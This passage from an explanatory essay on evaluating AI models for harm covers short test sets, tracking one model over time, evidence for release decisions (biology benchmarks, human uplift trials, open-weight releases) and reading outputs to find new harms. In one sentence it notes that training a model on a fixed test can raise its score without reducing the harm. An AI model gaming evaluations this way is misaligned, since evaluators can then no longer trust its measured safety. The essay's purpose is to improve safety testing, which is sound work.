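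That is about 50 to 150 questions, few enough for people to read every answer and check that the judge treats all the models equally. But a short test that predicts the score on a long one has the same weaknesses as the long one. Evaluators also need to update the short test. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information about new models, although some difficult ones still do.

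#### Tracking one model over time

Indirect measurement also works well for detecting changes in a single model, provided that the questions, judge and policy stay the same. *EvalSafetyGap* points out that a test can be useful for detecting a real change even if it measures overall ability poorly. The exam method can even detect when a company changes a model without announcing it.

If evaluators replace the judge, they should also run the new one on the old answers to tell whether the model became safer or the judge more lenient. Human raters need a similar check because their standards may drift. Reading a few dozen answers from each version of the model would also help, since training a model to do well on a fixed test may improve its score without reducing the harm.

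#### Approving a release

Approving a model requires more direct evidence, because the developer needs to know whether it is safe enough, not only whether it is safer than another. As METR explains, low scores on biology benchmarks used to be reassuring, because a model that knew less biology than experts was unlikely to help an attacker much. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, and a high score doesn't show how dangerous they are. Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and similarly found that models quickly reach the top of the public benchmarks, but that the implications for real risk are unclear.

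Trials with people are more informative but slow. Companies typically have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. METR's proposal to run trials twice a year makes sense for a company that can strengthen its safeguards after release, but not for the developer of an open-weight model, who can't take back copies that people have downloaded.

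The *Beam Model Technical Report* combines tests of knowledge, refusals and multi-step tasks with a study of people using the model. It concludes that the model adds almost nothing to the biological weapons risk from existing open models. This comparison is sensible for one release, but a series of models could each pass it by adding only a little risk while the total kept growing. OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2, as Turner describes them, include simulated laboratory work with three harmless organisms. This is closer to a real attack than a multiple-choice question, but a simulation can't show whether the work would succeed in a laboratory.

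Even a laboratory trial measures the chance of an attack only indirectly. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent, so they evidently thought many other obstacles would remain. For harms such as racist abuse, the output itself does much of the damage, so reading a sample of outputs measures the harm much more directly.

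#### Discovering new harms

People still need to read some outputs to discover harms that nobody has anticipated. Automated tools can group similar answers or select unusual ones, but a person has to recognise why an answer might hurt someone. The readers don't need to see the most extreme material, since an automated judge can already recognise much of it. They would do better to read ordinary conversations and answers that the judge passed as safe, which are more likely to show them something new and less likely to harm them.
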